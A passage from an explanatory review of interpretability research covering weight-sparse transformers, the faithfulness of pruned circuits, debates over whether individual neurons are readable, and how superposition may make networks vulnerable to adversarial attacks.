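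In the first layer, one neuron is active after either kind of opening quotation mark. A second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Much later in the network, an attention head uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value. Its query is nearly constant, so the head always attends to an opening mark and copies its type from the second neuron. The model then predicts a double closing mark if the copied value is positive and a single one if it is negative.

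The two neurons and the two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. This makes Gao and colleagues optimistic that someone could have found the circuit without knowing the task, just by following connections. They also found that some, but not all, of the nodes had a single meaning on ordinary code as well.

A second circuit closes a list with one bracket, or with two if the list is inside another list. One channel detects opening brackets. An attention head averages this signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head applies a threshold to the average to determine whether the list is nested.

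Averaging makes the bracket count depend on the length of the text. Two opening brackets among 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but among 100 tokens they give 0.02, which is less than one bracket among 20. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would treat long nested lists as flat, and it did. Putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list could also make the model treat the list as nested. These tests used the complete model, so they are better evidence than the circuit's performance on the task it was selected for. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, so they may count brackets in the same way.

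However, the diagram of the bracket circuit is simpler than the model. Its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers left out another 59 attention channels and neurons, which have 1,217 more connections. After checking that some nodes were redundant, they also removed them by hand and strengthened others to compensate. They doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without task examples. Each circuit they explained took about a day of a researcher's work, and they chose tasks that looked simple.

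In harder tasks, concepts were often still spread over several nodes that also had other functions, though less so than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest that much wider models might fix this, or that a little sharing of nodes between concepts may always be useful.

### The cost of sparse training

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability, partly because graphics chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers and gain little from scattered zeros. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the circuits for dense blocks can do about 989 trillion operations per second, while the rest of the chip can do about 60 trillion. Better software would help, but Gao and colleagues argue that even specialised hardware couldn't close the gap, because it would need extra space to send each weight to the right place.

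They also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Barez and colleagues still listed both problems as unsolved in November 2026. A large dense table that predicts the next token from the current one alone also helped the models. The table is easy to understand, and with it the sparse part doesn't need to memorise common pairs of tokens.

Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone will train frontier models this way. They would like to build a series of readable models up to the ability of GPT-3, a 2020 language model, in the hope that larger dense models contain similar circuits.

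### Whether the circuits match the model

A small circuit can perform a task without being the one the model uses. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their test is weaker than causal scrubbing, which their circuits don't fully pass. Their test fixes the supposedly irrelevant nodes at their average values. Causal scrubbing instead replaces them with values they take on other text, and also swaps the values of nodes that supposedly mean the same thing.

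In February 2026, a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme published a replication using models trained on simple English stories. It tested three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, working out which of two people a pronoun refers to, and deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark. In the two pronoun tasks, the weight-sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model. In the question task, only two of the weight-sparse models did, and the difference was smaller.

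This replication counted nodes, while Gao and colleagues counted connections. A circuit in a sparse model will have fewer connections than one with the same number of nodes in a dense model, because most of the sparse model's possible connections are zero. The pronoun results suggest that the original finding wasn't only an effect of counting connections.

The researcher then gave the pruning method a nonsense task, in which the model had to follow a sentence about a man with "is" and a sentence about a woman with "when". No model would have learned this from the stories, but pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right over 95% of the time. The ordinary pronoun task needed about 10 nodes, so the nonsense task was only a little harder.

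This can happen because pruning searches through so many possibilities. A model with 10,000 nodes has about 10⁸⁷ subsets of 30 nodes, and for almost any simple behaviour, a few of them may produce it when everything else is switched off. Researchers have similarly found readable autoencoder entries in random networks. In both cases, the method can succeed without finding anything the model had learned.

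Circuits for the real tasks also differed from the models they came from. In one model, an attention head attended to the person's name, as expected. In the pruned version, it attended equally to every token and still worked, because the remaining nodes were active only on names. Some nodes also changed roles. One was positive on male names in the full model but negative on female names in the circuit. Another distinguished questions from statements in the circuit but not in the full model.

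The clearest failure involved sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". The pruning examples always had one man and one woman, so a circuit could use the first person's gender, which is the correct method, or choose the opposite of the second person's gender. This shortcut fails when both people have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of same-gender sentences, so it can't have relied on the shortcut. Of 100 pruning runs with different random starts, 77 reached the target loss, and many of those found a circuit that was almost always wrong on same-gender sentences.

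Part of the problem was layer normalisation. Pruning removes most of the activity and normalisation amplifies what is left, so a few nodes can produce an effect that originally took many. Fixing the normalisation scale at its original value made the circuits much larger. It also made them generalise better in one model but worse in another, so normalisation can't be the only problem.

The replication replaced inactive nodes with zero instead of their average because this gave smaller circuits. The researcher later thought that averages might have been more faithful, though they would have taken about 100 nodes for matching a pronoun to a name. The failures may therefore be weaker evidence against the circuits of Gao and colleagues. Their successful prediction about long lists is evidence that at least one of those circuits captured something real.

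The researcher blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about whether sparse training itself is promising. A fair test would require finding a pruning method that gives faithful circuits, then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits. Until then, the 16-fold difference is evidence that weight-sparse models contain smaller circuits that can do these tasks, but it is weaker evidence about how the models do them.

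### Reading single weights

One way to avoid these problems is to study weights without choosing a task or searching for a circuit. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed one weight at a time and recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed. They then gave the most affected places to a language model, which wrote up to 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters. Each rule was a short program, such as one that checks whether the current word is *import* or *from*.

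To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied and measured how much of the lost performance came back. They then repeated the test, restoring the weight only where the rule didn't apply. A good rule should recover at least 75% of the lost performance in the first test and no more than 25% in the second. It also has to apply to no more than half of the text, because a rule that always applied would recover all the lost performance even though it described nothing specific.

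The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights in the feedforward layers that had such a rule. The strictest test required a rule to hold reliably across ten new samples of text.

| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, simple stories (from the replication) | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, simple stories (from the replication) | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
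| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The study's summary gives 12 to 31% for sparse models. The conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026), gives 17 to 35% for sparse models and 5 to 9% for dense ones, which matches the results on new text.

The two models trained on stories make the fairest comparison, because they have the same design and training data. Under the strictest test, the sparse model had over six times the dense model's share of interpretable weights. It also had far fewer weights to explain, because about 98% of its weights are zero. Out of every 100 weights, fewer than two remain unexplained in the sparse model, compared with more than 98 in the dense model.

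Some of the difference may come from how easy the weights are to measure. A sparse model uses fewer weights, so each tends to matter more, and rules are easier to find for weights with large effects. About a quarter of the sparse models' most important weights passed the strictest test. Pass rates varied by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, but they were always higher for the sparse models.

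Single weights can reveal details that a label for the whole neuron misses. One neuron in the Python model responds to numbers, and its nine input weights include separate rules for one-, two- and three-digit numbers. A neuron in the story model responds to verbs such as "said" and "whispered". Some of its weights activate it on these verbs, and others suppress it on "thought" and "believed", which might otherwise activate it.

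The rules describe when a weight matters but not what it contributes. They can also use only nearby tokens, so the method would miss a weight that depends on whether a phrase is about a person. For one weight in the string-closing circuit, no rule about the current token worked, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. Once rules could use the preceding eight tokens, the best one passed easily. The percentages are therefore probably too low, but most nonzero weights in these sparse models still have no short description.

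### Sparse connections for existing models

Since nobody is likely to train a frontier model with sparse weights, researchers have looked for ways to apply the idea to existing dense models. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a finished dense one and connected the two at each layer with "bridges", which translate the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. Training rewards accurate translations, as well as final predictions that stay close to the dense model's when one model handles the early layers and the other handles the rest.

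If the translation works, changing an understood node in the sparse model should have a predictable effect on the dense one. Gao and colleagues set the channel that represents the type of quotation mark to "single" in a string that had opened with a double mark, then translated the change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. Both tests used hand-picked nodes in models with four layers, so they show that bridges can work but not how much of a dense model the bridges cover.

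Without a bridge, it is hard to tell whether a sparse and a dense model use the same circuit. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained both kinds of model to choose the next step in simple logical proofs. The overlap between the attention heads in the two circuits was high, but many heads had tied scores, and the overlap fell sharply when they broke ties at random. The overlap between groups of connections was sometimes close to chance. In their sparse model, 75% of the weights were zero, far fewer than in the models of Gao and colleagues.

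*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) also made connections sparse directly, by continuing to train two existing dense models with a penalty on the number of links between tokens in their attention heads. The weights stayed dense, but each head took information from very few tokens. In GPT-2, an average head kept 0.22% of its links, or about five of the 2,080 possible in a passage of 64 tokens. A model with seven billion parameters kept 0.44%. The loss rose only slightly, from 3.48 to about 3.50 in GPT-2 and from 2.25 to about 2.29 in the larger model. Circuits for particular tasks then needed up to four times fewer heads and up to 100 times fewer connections between components. This makes it much easier to see where information goes, but it doesn't make it easier to see what the dense layers do with that information.

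In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximated a dense weight matrix W from an existing model as a product AB of two matrices that are mostly zeros. This creates a layer of new units between A and B, each connected to a few inputs and a few outputs. These units typically gave circuits with fewer connections than transcoders that preserved the model's predictions equally well, and fitting them took less than 1% as much data. The method worked on one matrix of a model with 27 billion parameters. Yan and colleagues also replaced all 48 attention and feedforward matrices in GPT-2 Small, but this required further training because the small errors in each matrix added up. Their main measure is circuit size, so it is still unclear whether people can understand most of the new units.

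Simply deleting the least important weights of a finished model doesn't seem to be enough. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70% or 90% of the weights of an image classifier and then trained it further to recover accuracy. The remaining weights formed more distinct groups. To see whether decisions had become simpler, Zhang looked for the circuit behind each of 100 image categories. To guard against some of the problems in the replication, Zhang required the circuits to reproduce the model's own decisions, including its mistakes, prevented layer normalisation from amplifying the remaining nodes, and compared circuits only when they matched their models equally well.

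The circuits in the pruned models contained three to nine times fewer weights, but only because those models had fewer weights overall. They had slightly more nodes than the original model's circuits, which already used an average of 15% of about 74,000 nodes. Without the safeguard on normalisation, the pruned models' circuits would have looked smaller.

Zhang's classifiers kept 10 to 30% of their weights, while the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues kept about 0.1%, so the difference in sparsity could explain the different results. But when the weights were removed probably matters too. Zhang removed them after the classifiers had learned to spread each decision over thousands of nodes, and further training put little pressure on them to reorganise those nodes. Gao and colleagues tightened the limit on weights during training, when their models could still form compact circuits.

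## Whether ordinary neurons are already sparse and readable

Researchers use sparse codes and sparse weights because ordinary neurons seem to mix unrelated things. In 2026, several groups argued that researchers had overestimated this problem. If they are right, people can read an ordinary network directly and have much less reason to make networks larger or sparser.

"Neurons are readable" can mean that only a few neurons matter for any one input, that each neuron does one job, or that someone can understand a whole behaviour by reading the neurons involved. A network could have one of these properties without the others.

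### Circuits made of neurons

Circuit-tracing studies had generally found that circuits made of autoencoder entries were much smaller than circuits made of neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, from the research organisation Transluce, argues that this comparison was unfair. A feedforward layer computes its neurons' activations, multiplies them by a matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream. Earlier studies had measured the result of the multiplication, in which each axis mixes all the neurons and need not be interpretable. In Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B, circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of these mixed outputs.

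The main test was subject–verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", the model should prefer "does" to "do". Each sentence has a partner in which the subject's number is different, here "The athletes that the managers like". To choose the neurons for a circuit, the researchers gave each one a score:

(activation on the sentence − activation on its partner) × slope

The slope is how quickly the model's preference for the right verb changes as the neuron's activation changes. If a neuron's activation is 3 on the singular sentence and 1 on the plural one, and the slope is 0.5, its score is (3 − 1) × 0.5 = 1. They averaged each neuron's scores over 300 sentence pairs and kept the highest-scoring neurons.

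The slope is hard to estimate because it changes between the two activations. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages the slope over several points between them (ten in this study). The researchers got better circuits with RelP, which holds parts of the calculation, such as the attention weights, fixed at their values on the sentence. The rest of the calculation is close to linear, so one estimate of the slope is enough.

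They then tested each circuit on 40 new pairs, with every neuron outside the circuit fixed at its average activation. If *m* is the model's preference for the right verb, then

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with no neurons) / (m with all neurons − m with no neurons).

Suppose *m* is 4 in the full model and 0 when every neuron is at its average. A circuit that keeps *m* at 3.8 has a faithfulness of 0.95. The researchers also removed the circuit and left everything else, which should bring *m* close to 0.

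About 200 neurons were enough for almost perfect results on both tests, and circuits made of autoencoder entries were no sparser. The model has about 460,000 neurons, and the method counts each one separately at every token. The finding also held when the researchers scored neurons without partner sentences, which matters because ordinary text doesn't come in matched pairs.

Pruning can find circuits for nonsense tasks that a model never learned. This is less of a concern here because the method ranks neurons by their estimated effect in the intact model instead of searching through combinations, and because removing the circuit destroyed the behaviour. However, the attention heads kept working normally during these tests. In "The athlete that the managers like", attention largely carries the information that "athlete" is singular past "managers" to the main verb, so the 200 neurons are only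 part of the mechanism. The test also didn't require anyone to say what the neurons represent.

The researchers did look at meanings in another task, in which the model names the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small groups of neurons represented the intermediate steps, such as getting from the city to its state, and changing those neurons' activations changed the answer. Other researchers had found similar steps using learned codes. Reading the steps from neurons doesn't require training a second network, and it avoids the unexplained remainder that an autoencoder leaves.

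### The early evidence for tangled neurons

The best-known polysemantic neuron, in the early image classifier InceptionV1, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues also described the original example of superposition, a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature in neurons that weren't otherwise in use, so that later neurons could recover it.

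In October 2026, one of them, Cammarata, retracted this interpretation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire. He writes that no later neuron reads the car feature from that combination and that, to his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit of this kind. He calls the essay informal and its main claim a working hypothesis.

In *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (2026), the Chinese journalist 高 describes the new explanations, which are mostly about shape. The cat-and-car neuron detects V-shaped outlines. Fox faces, flames and the jets of a fireboat also activate it, while balls, wheels and round faces suppress it. The supposed dog neurons detect symmetrical things that face the camera, such as dogs and cars, and pass the signal to both dog and car neurons in later layers.

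Researchers used to study a neuron by generating an image that activated it as strongly as possible. The training images contained many more dogs than cars, so the generated images tended to look more like dogs. Cammarata's team generated images that activated the neuron more like real photographs do, and looked at what suppresses it.

People can easily find some shape that two objects share, so a V shape common to cats and cars wouldn't be convincing by itself. If the neuron detects Vs, it should respond to any V and not to a cat's face seen from an angle that hides the shape. The fox and fireboat examples fit this account, but images chosen without looking at the neuron's activity would be a stricter test.

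Cammarata also retrained the network with later architectural improvements meant to help deep layers learn, keeping the size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer are easy to interpret, but 99–100% of those in the new version's last layer were. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smallest versions represented broader concepts. A small version might have one neuron for cars, while a large one had neurons for many specific kinds of car. This doesn't fit the idea that networks pack unrelated features together when they run out of room, which predicts that the smallest versions would have the most confusing neurons.

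高 reports a more extreme experiment in which Cammarata cut an early layer from 480 neurons to ten and trained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were readable. One combined what had been ten separate detectors for curves at different angles, and two others handled circular shapes.

That experiment is weaker evidence against packing than it may seem. In Elhage and colleagues' toy model, common features didn't share neurons even when neurons were scarce. Curves appear in nearly every photograph, so the toy model would also predict ten clean neurons. The last layer is a better test because any particular kind of car is rare. But the toy model also tends to give important features their own neurons, and the classifier is trained specifically to tell image categories apart. Packing would be most likely among rare and unimportant features, and a language model probably has far more of those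 than an image classifier.

Other evidence on image models is less favourable to neurons. In the large study of image models, people found the units of GoogLeNet, which is the same network as InceptionV1, slightly easier to predict than those of the newest designs. Cammarata's account suggests the opposite, although the study's task has the problems that Colin and colleagues identified. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* finds that explanations of the image classifier AlexNet are less complete and harder to understand when they use neurons than when they use principal components, the directions along which activity varies most. AlexNet is older than InceptionV1, so it also lacks the improvements that Cammarata credits.

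The evidence about autoencoders also conflicts. 高 reports that Cammarata found autoencoder entries that responded several times more broadly than the original neurons, and suggests that some supposedly disentangled features may be artefacts of the method. But Shabalin and Piotrowski found learned entries that typically fired less often than the neurons they matched.

### Whether a neuron has one job

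Neurons in many current language models are a little more complicated than the ones in the toy models. Each multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs, *g* and *u*:

a = SiLU(g) × u

SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU. If *u* is −2, the activation is about −5.7 when *g* is 3, but only about 0.3 when *g* is −3. So *g* acts as a gate that determines whether the neuron is clearly active, and *u* mostly determines the sign. The neuron then adds its activation times a fixed vector *w* to the residual stream, so a negative activation adds a vector in the opposite direction to *w*. Cammarata counts the positive and negative sides as separate "poles" because each can have a different function.

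From preliminary audits of Alibaba's language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. The share of whole neurons with one job per pole is lower than 90%, and would be about 81% if a neuron's two poles were independent. In a 2023 project that he started at OpenAI, only about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure.

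Many of the poles that respond mainly to one thing also respond to smaller, related things. Cammarata explains these extra responses with "recursive generalization", the idea that a neuron develops new responses during training that grow out of its earlier ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then also "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would call the neuron polysemantic.

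However, "related" can be interpreted very loosely. In an example from 高, a neuron first responds to rapeseed flowers, then to yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli. A chain like that could connect almost any two concepts. Cammarata's observations of neurons growing during training are more persuasive, because a link invented afterwards wouldn't have to match the order in which the responses appeared. Even so, someone who sees the rapeseed neuron fire still has to work out whether the picture contains a flower or broccoli.

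The 90% also depends on which activations researchers include and what they count as one thing. Weaker activations generally add more related things. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him, and a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Similar idioms in two languages could count as one thing or two. Some activations seem unrelated only because of the tools' limits. The Titanic neuron often fires when "boat" is about to be the next word, but the tool used only the preceding text and classed these cases as unrelated. When Cammarata looked more closely at small samples and considered strong activations, about 97% of the neurons weren't arbitrary mixtures. He advises against treating any of these numbers as precise.

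This helps explain the gap between the 90% figure and the poor ratings neurons received in Bricken and colleagues' blind evaluation, which included weak activations. Their one-layer model was also tiny, so each neuron probably represented more features.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed the essay with a more systematic study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, which Cammarata co-wrote. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, they examined what each neuron does instead of whether the texts that activate it look alike. They traced strong activations to the earlier neurons that caused them and the later neurons that used them, then grouped activations with similar traces into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron, for example, has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons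 are genuinely polysemantic.

AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Using these descriptions, a second model could distinguish passages where a neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easy because a description can be too broad and still score well. For a neuron that fires on "Colorado", the description "places in the western United States" would do almost as well as "Colorado" if the random passages were about cooking and tax law.

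In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron, which makes the model's predictions worse, and then put back activations that a model had predicted token by token from the neuron's description. This reversed 73% of the damage that the test could reverse. For example, if removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and the test could reverse at most 0.008 of that, a 73% recovery would be about 0.006. A vague description should do badly because it would predict activations on the wrong tokens. The result covers only strong activations, though. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, so the descriptions seem to capture what activates a neuron most strongly.

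*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron in a version of Llama 3.1 8B is active for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs seem unrelated, but for both, the neuron adds the token "John". An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention the name. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

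This comes close to testing a prediction of superposition. In the absolute-value experiment of Elhage and colleagues, a shared neuron contributed to the outputs for two features whenever it was active. If language models often computed this way, their neurons should regularly add two unrelated concepts at once. The low figure suggests that they rarely do, at least among concepts the method can detect. The method expresses a neuron's output in terms of tokens, so it could miss a component that doesn't correspond to any word.

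The "John" neuron also shows that the number of functions a neuron has depends on whether one looks at the inputs that activate it or at its effect on the model's output. Someone monitoring a model for discussion of password cracking would find this neuron ambiguous, but it would be very clear to someone who wants to know why the model wrote "John".

### How many neurons each prediction needs

Tigges and colleagues argue that weak activations matter much less than strong ones. For each token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's selected experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The loss rose by 2.9%. If it had started at 2, for example, it would have risen to about 2.06, and the typical probability of the right token would have fallen by about 6%. The removed neurons change from token to token, so this doesn't mean that the model could do without 92% of its neurons,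 but it gives some justification for focusing on strong activations when describing a neuron.

These results all came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) ran a similar test on 23 models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, six of them mixture-of-experts models and the rest dense. It fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token.

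Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed per token was about 20 times as high. The number rose in all four dense families:

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
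| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

So larger models are sparser as a percentage, but each prediction involves more neurons to interpret. These counts are probably higher than necessary, because a strongly activated neuron may barely affect the prediction. Selecting neurons by their effects instead of their activations might preserve the loss with fewer of them.

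The counts are also much higher than the 200 or so neurons in the subject–verb circuit, but those 200 neurons account only for the model's preference for one verb form over another. Preserving the loss means preserving everything that helps the model predict the next token, including the topic, the style and the rest of the grammar. So one narrow choice could depend on a few hundred neurons while the full prediction depends on hundreds of thousands.

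inneratom-ai also found that the 92.2% figure makes the original model look sparser than it is. Besides the experts that the router selects, the model has a shared expert that runs on every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. Once its neurons are included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together brings this down to 12%. That is still sparse, but it is about one and a half times the original figure.

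The router may also make neurons inside experts look more selective by sorting tokens beforehand, and this may have affected the single-neuron tests by Herbst and colleagues. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. This may matter less in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token is being processed, but inneratom-ai has not yet run the check there.

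### The choice of texts

A neuron can appear to have only one function because it hasn't been tested on inputs that would reveal another. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) makes this objection to the Goodfire studies. People want to interpret models largely to predict their behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so descriptions that work on familiar text may not help much. The essay suggests that an explanation of what a model will do should tell people more than they would learn by reading the prompt.

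It also lists kinds of text to test, including patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, random words, "glitch tokens" that provoke strange behaviour, system prompts, and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). A neuron labelled "Colorado" might do something else when the input is gibberish, which would make the label least reliable in the situations that most worry safety researchers.

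The concern has some precedent in a 2021 study, cited by Shone and Dunlap, in which Bolukbasi and colleagues found that explanations of neurons changed with the dataset. The theory of superposition also gives a reason to expect it. Features that share a neuron interfere least when they rarely occur together, so a neuron's second meaning may be something that ordinary text hardly ever contains. Tigges and colleagues used a collection of 10 billion tokens, which makes it less likely that they missed something merely uncommon. A feature present on one token in a million would still appear about 10,000 times. But more text of the same kind wouldn't help with inputs that are absent from the collection altogether. The objection remains untested, since the essay proposes these experiments but doesn't report any.

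### From neurons to whole behaviours

Even if nearly every neuron had one job, people would still have to work out how the neurons act together. Factual knowledge, for example, seems to depend on many neurons at once. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. This is closer to what Olah calls composition than to packing, since each neuron contributes something that makes sense by itself. Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so people don't have to relearn what it means at every layer.

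Neurons communicate through the residual stream, which may be packed even if they aren't. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 460,000 neurons write to a stream with 4,096 dimensions, so their output vectors can't all be at right angles. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects models near full capacity to have something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. She argues that the stream needs compression much more, and that superposition everywhere would create so much interference that correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worthwhile. She also points out that a method for splitting a model's weights into separate components found fewer active components in the feedforward layers than there were neurons, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the neurons were packed.

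If she is right, both sides have a point. Individual neurons could be clean even if the connections between them include interference weights, because a neuron reading from a packed stream also picks up traces of unrelated signals. A list of neuron labels wouldn't show which connections are useful and which are interference.

This may be why experts disagree strongly about the Goodfire results. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary based on an article in MIT Technology Review, reports some of their doubts. Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks Cammarata's essay is little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it changes the overall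 picture much.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can't be compared directly, because the first refers to how much of a model's computation people understand and the second to how many poles have one main job. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons for a single token. Reading their labels at one per second would take about 80 hours, and the reader would still have to work out how the neurons combine to produce the prediction. Cammarata says it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

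Neurons can be useful even when they don't fully explain a behaviour. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Sparse autoencoders also did worse than simple probes in tests by Kantamneni and colleagues, and unlike neurons, they require training a dictionary first.

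The neurons were more competitive at changing behaviour, since adding their output vectors to the residual stream steered a model about as well as trained methods did. Comparing neurons before and after further training also helped an auditor find behaviours that the training had hidden in a model. Both uses require only some neurons that reliably indicate or influence a behaviour. Ruling out a hidden behaviour is much harder, because it would require knowing what all the other neurons can do, separately and together.

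## Whether shared neurons make networks easier to attack

Features that share neurons usually interfere very little, because few of them are present at once. But an attacker could slightly change many features together, including ones that never occur together in ordinary data, and the interference might add up. If attacks work this way, a network with one neuron per feature would be less robust to losing neurons but more robust to attacks.

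### How small changes add up

Suppose a target feature's direction overlaps by ε with the directions of *m* other features (here *m* counts features, not dimensions). An attacker can change the features by a total of β, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If the attacker spreads this evenly, each of the *m* features changes by β/√m and adds ε times that amount to the target's readout. The false signal is

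m × (β/√m) × ε = βε√m.

With β = 0.5, ε = 0.1 and m = 400, each feature changes by only 0.025 and adds 0.0025 to the readout. But 400 such contributions add up to 1, as much as the signal from a fully active feature. (Where an overlap is negative, the attacker lowers the feature instead of raising it.)

A random change of the same size typically shifts the readout by βε, or 0.05 in this example, because most of the contributions cancel. This is a twentieth of the attack's effect, so a packed network can be robust to random noise and still be easy to attack.

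The false signal also grows as features become more crowded and each gets a smaller share of a dimension. By the earlier measure, the target's share in this example is 1/(1 + mε²), or one fifth. If that share is D, the false signal is β√(1/D − 1). This is zero for a feature with a dimension to itself and about 1.2β in the pentagon, where each feature gets two fifths of a dimension.

Ordinary inputs are much safer. Shi and colleagues show that the false signal is at most kμ if at most *k* features are active, none of them is stronger than 1, and no overlap is larger than μ. Five active features with overlaps of 0.1 add a false signal of at most 0.5, and usually much less, which a negative bias can filter out. The attack gets around this limit by slightly activating hundreds of features.

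All of this assumes that the attacker can change the *m* features independently. This holds in a toy model, whose inputs are the features themselves. But someone attacking an image classifier can only change pixels, and changing one pixel affects many features at once. Some combinations of feature changes may require a large change to the image or be impossible. The formula therefore shows that a packed layer can be vulnerable, but not how vulnerable a particular network is.

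### Toy networks under attack

The idea that shared neurons make networks easier to attack comes from Elhage and colleagues, who noticed that every interference weight in their toy model gives an attacker a way to affect a feature. More training data wouldn't necessarily remove this weakness, because packing sparse features into shared neurons can be the best solution even with unlimited data.

They measured the effect with attacks of up to 10% of the average input's length. Gradient-based attacks, which follow the slope of the loss, worked badly on the sparsest inputs because a ReLU has no slope to follow when its output is zero. Instead, they calculated the most damaging change for each output feature and used the worst of these. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. They hesitated to say how much this explains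 about real networks, since there are good theories of adversarial examples that don't involve superposition.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained 30 toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions, and varied how often each feature occurred, from every input down to 10% of them. Their main attack added a little noise, to move off the flat parts of the ReLUs, and then took one step along the gradient. Networks with more features per dimension were again more vulnerable. With the calculated attacks of Elhage and colleagues, this correlation was about 0.99.

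The gradient attacks revealed one exception, a dip in vulnerability where networks arranged their features in opposite pairs. Gorton and Lewis don't explain the dip, but it suggests that vulnerability depends on the arrangement of features as well as their number.

Making features rarer changes the inputs as well as the packing, so these experiments don't fully isolate the effect of packing. Gorton and Lewis argue that rarer features should, if anything, make attacks harder, because fewer ReLUs are active to pass on a change. However, a network that represents more features also gives an attacker more features to change, whether or not they overlap. A better test would keep the features the same and change only the number of dimensions.

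### How overlaps shape an attack

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Each input in their artificial task contains some evidence for each of several classes, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. The network must pass this evidence through a layer that usually has fewer dimensions than there are classes. The researchers can recalculate the right answer after an attack, so they count an attack as successful only if it changes the network's answer without changing the right one.

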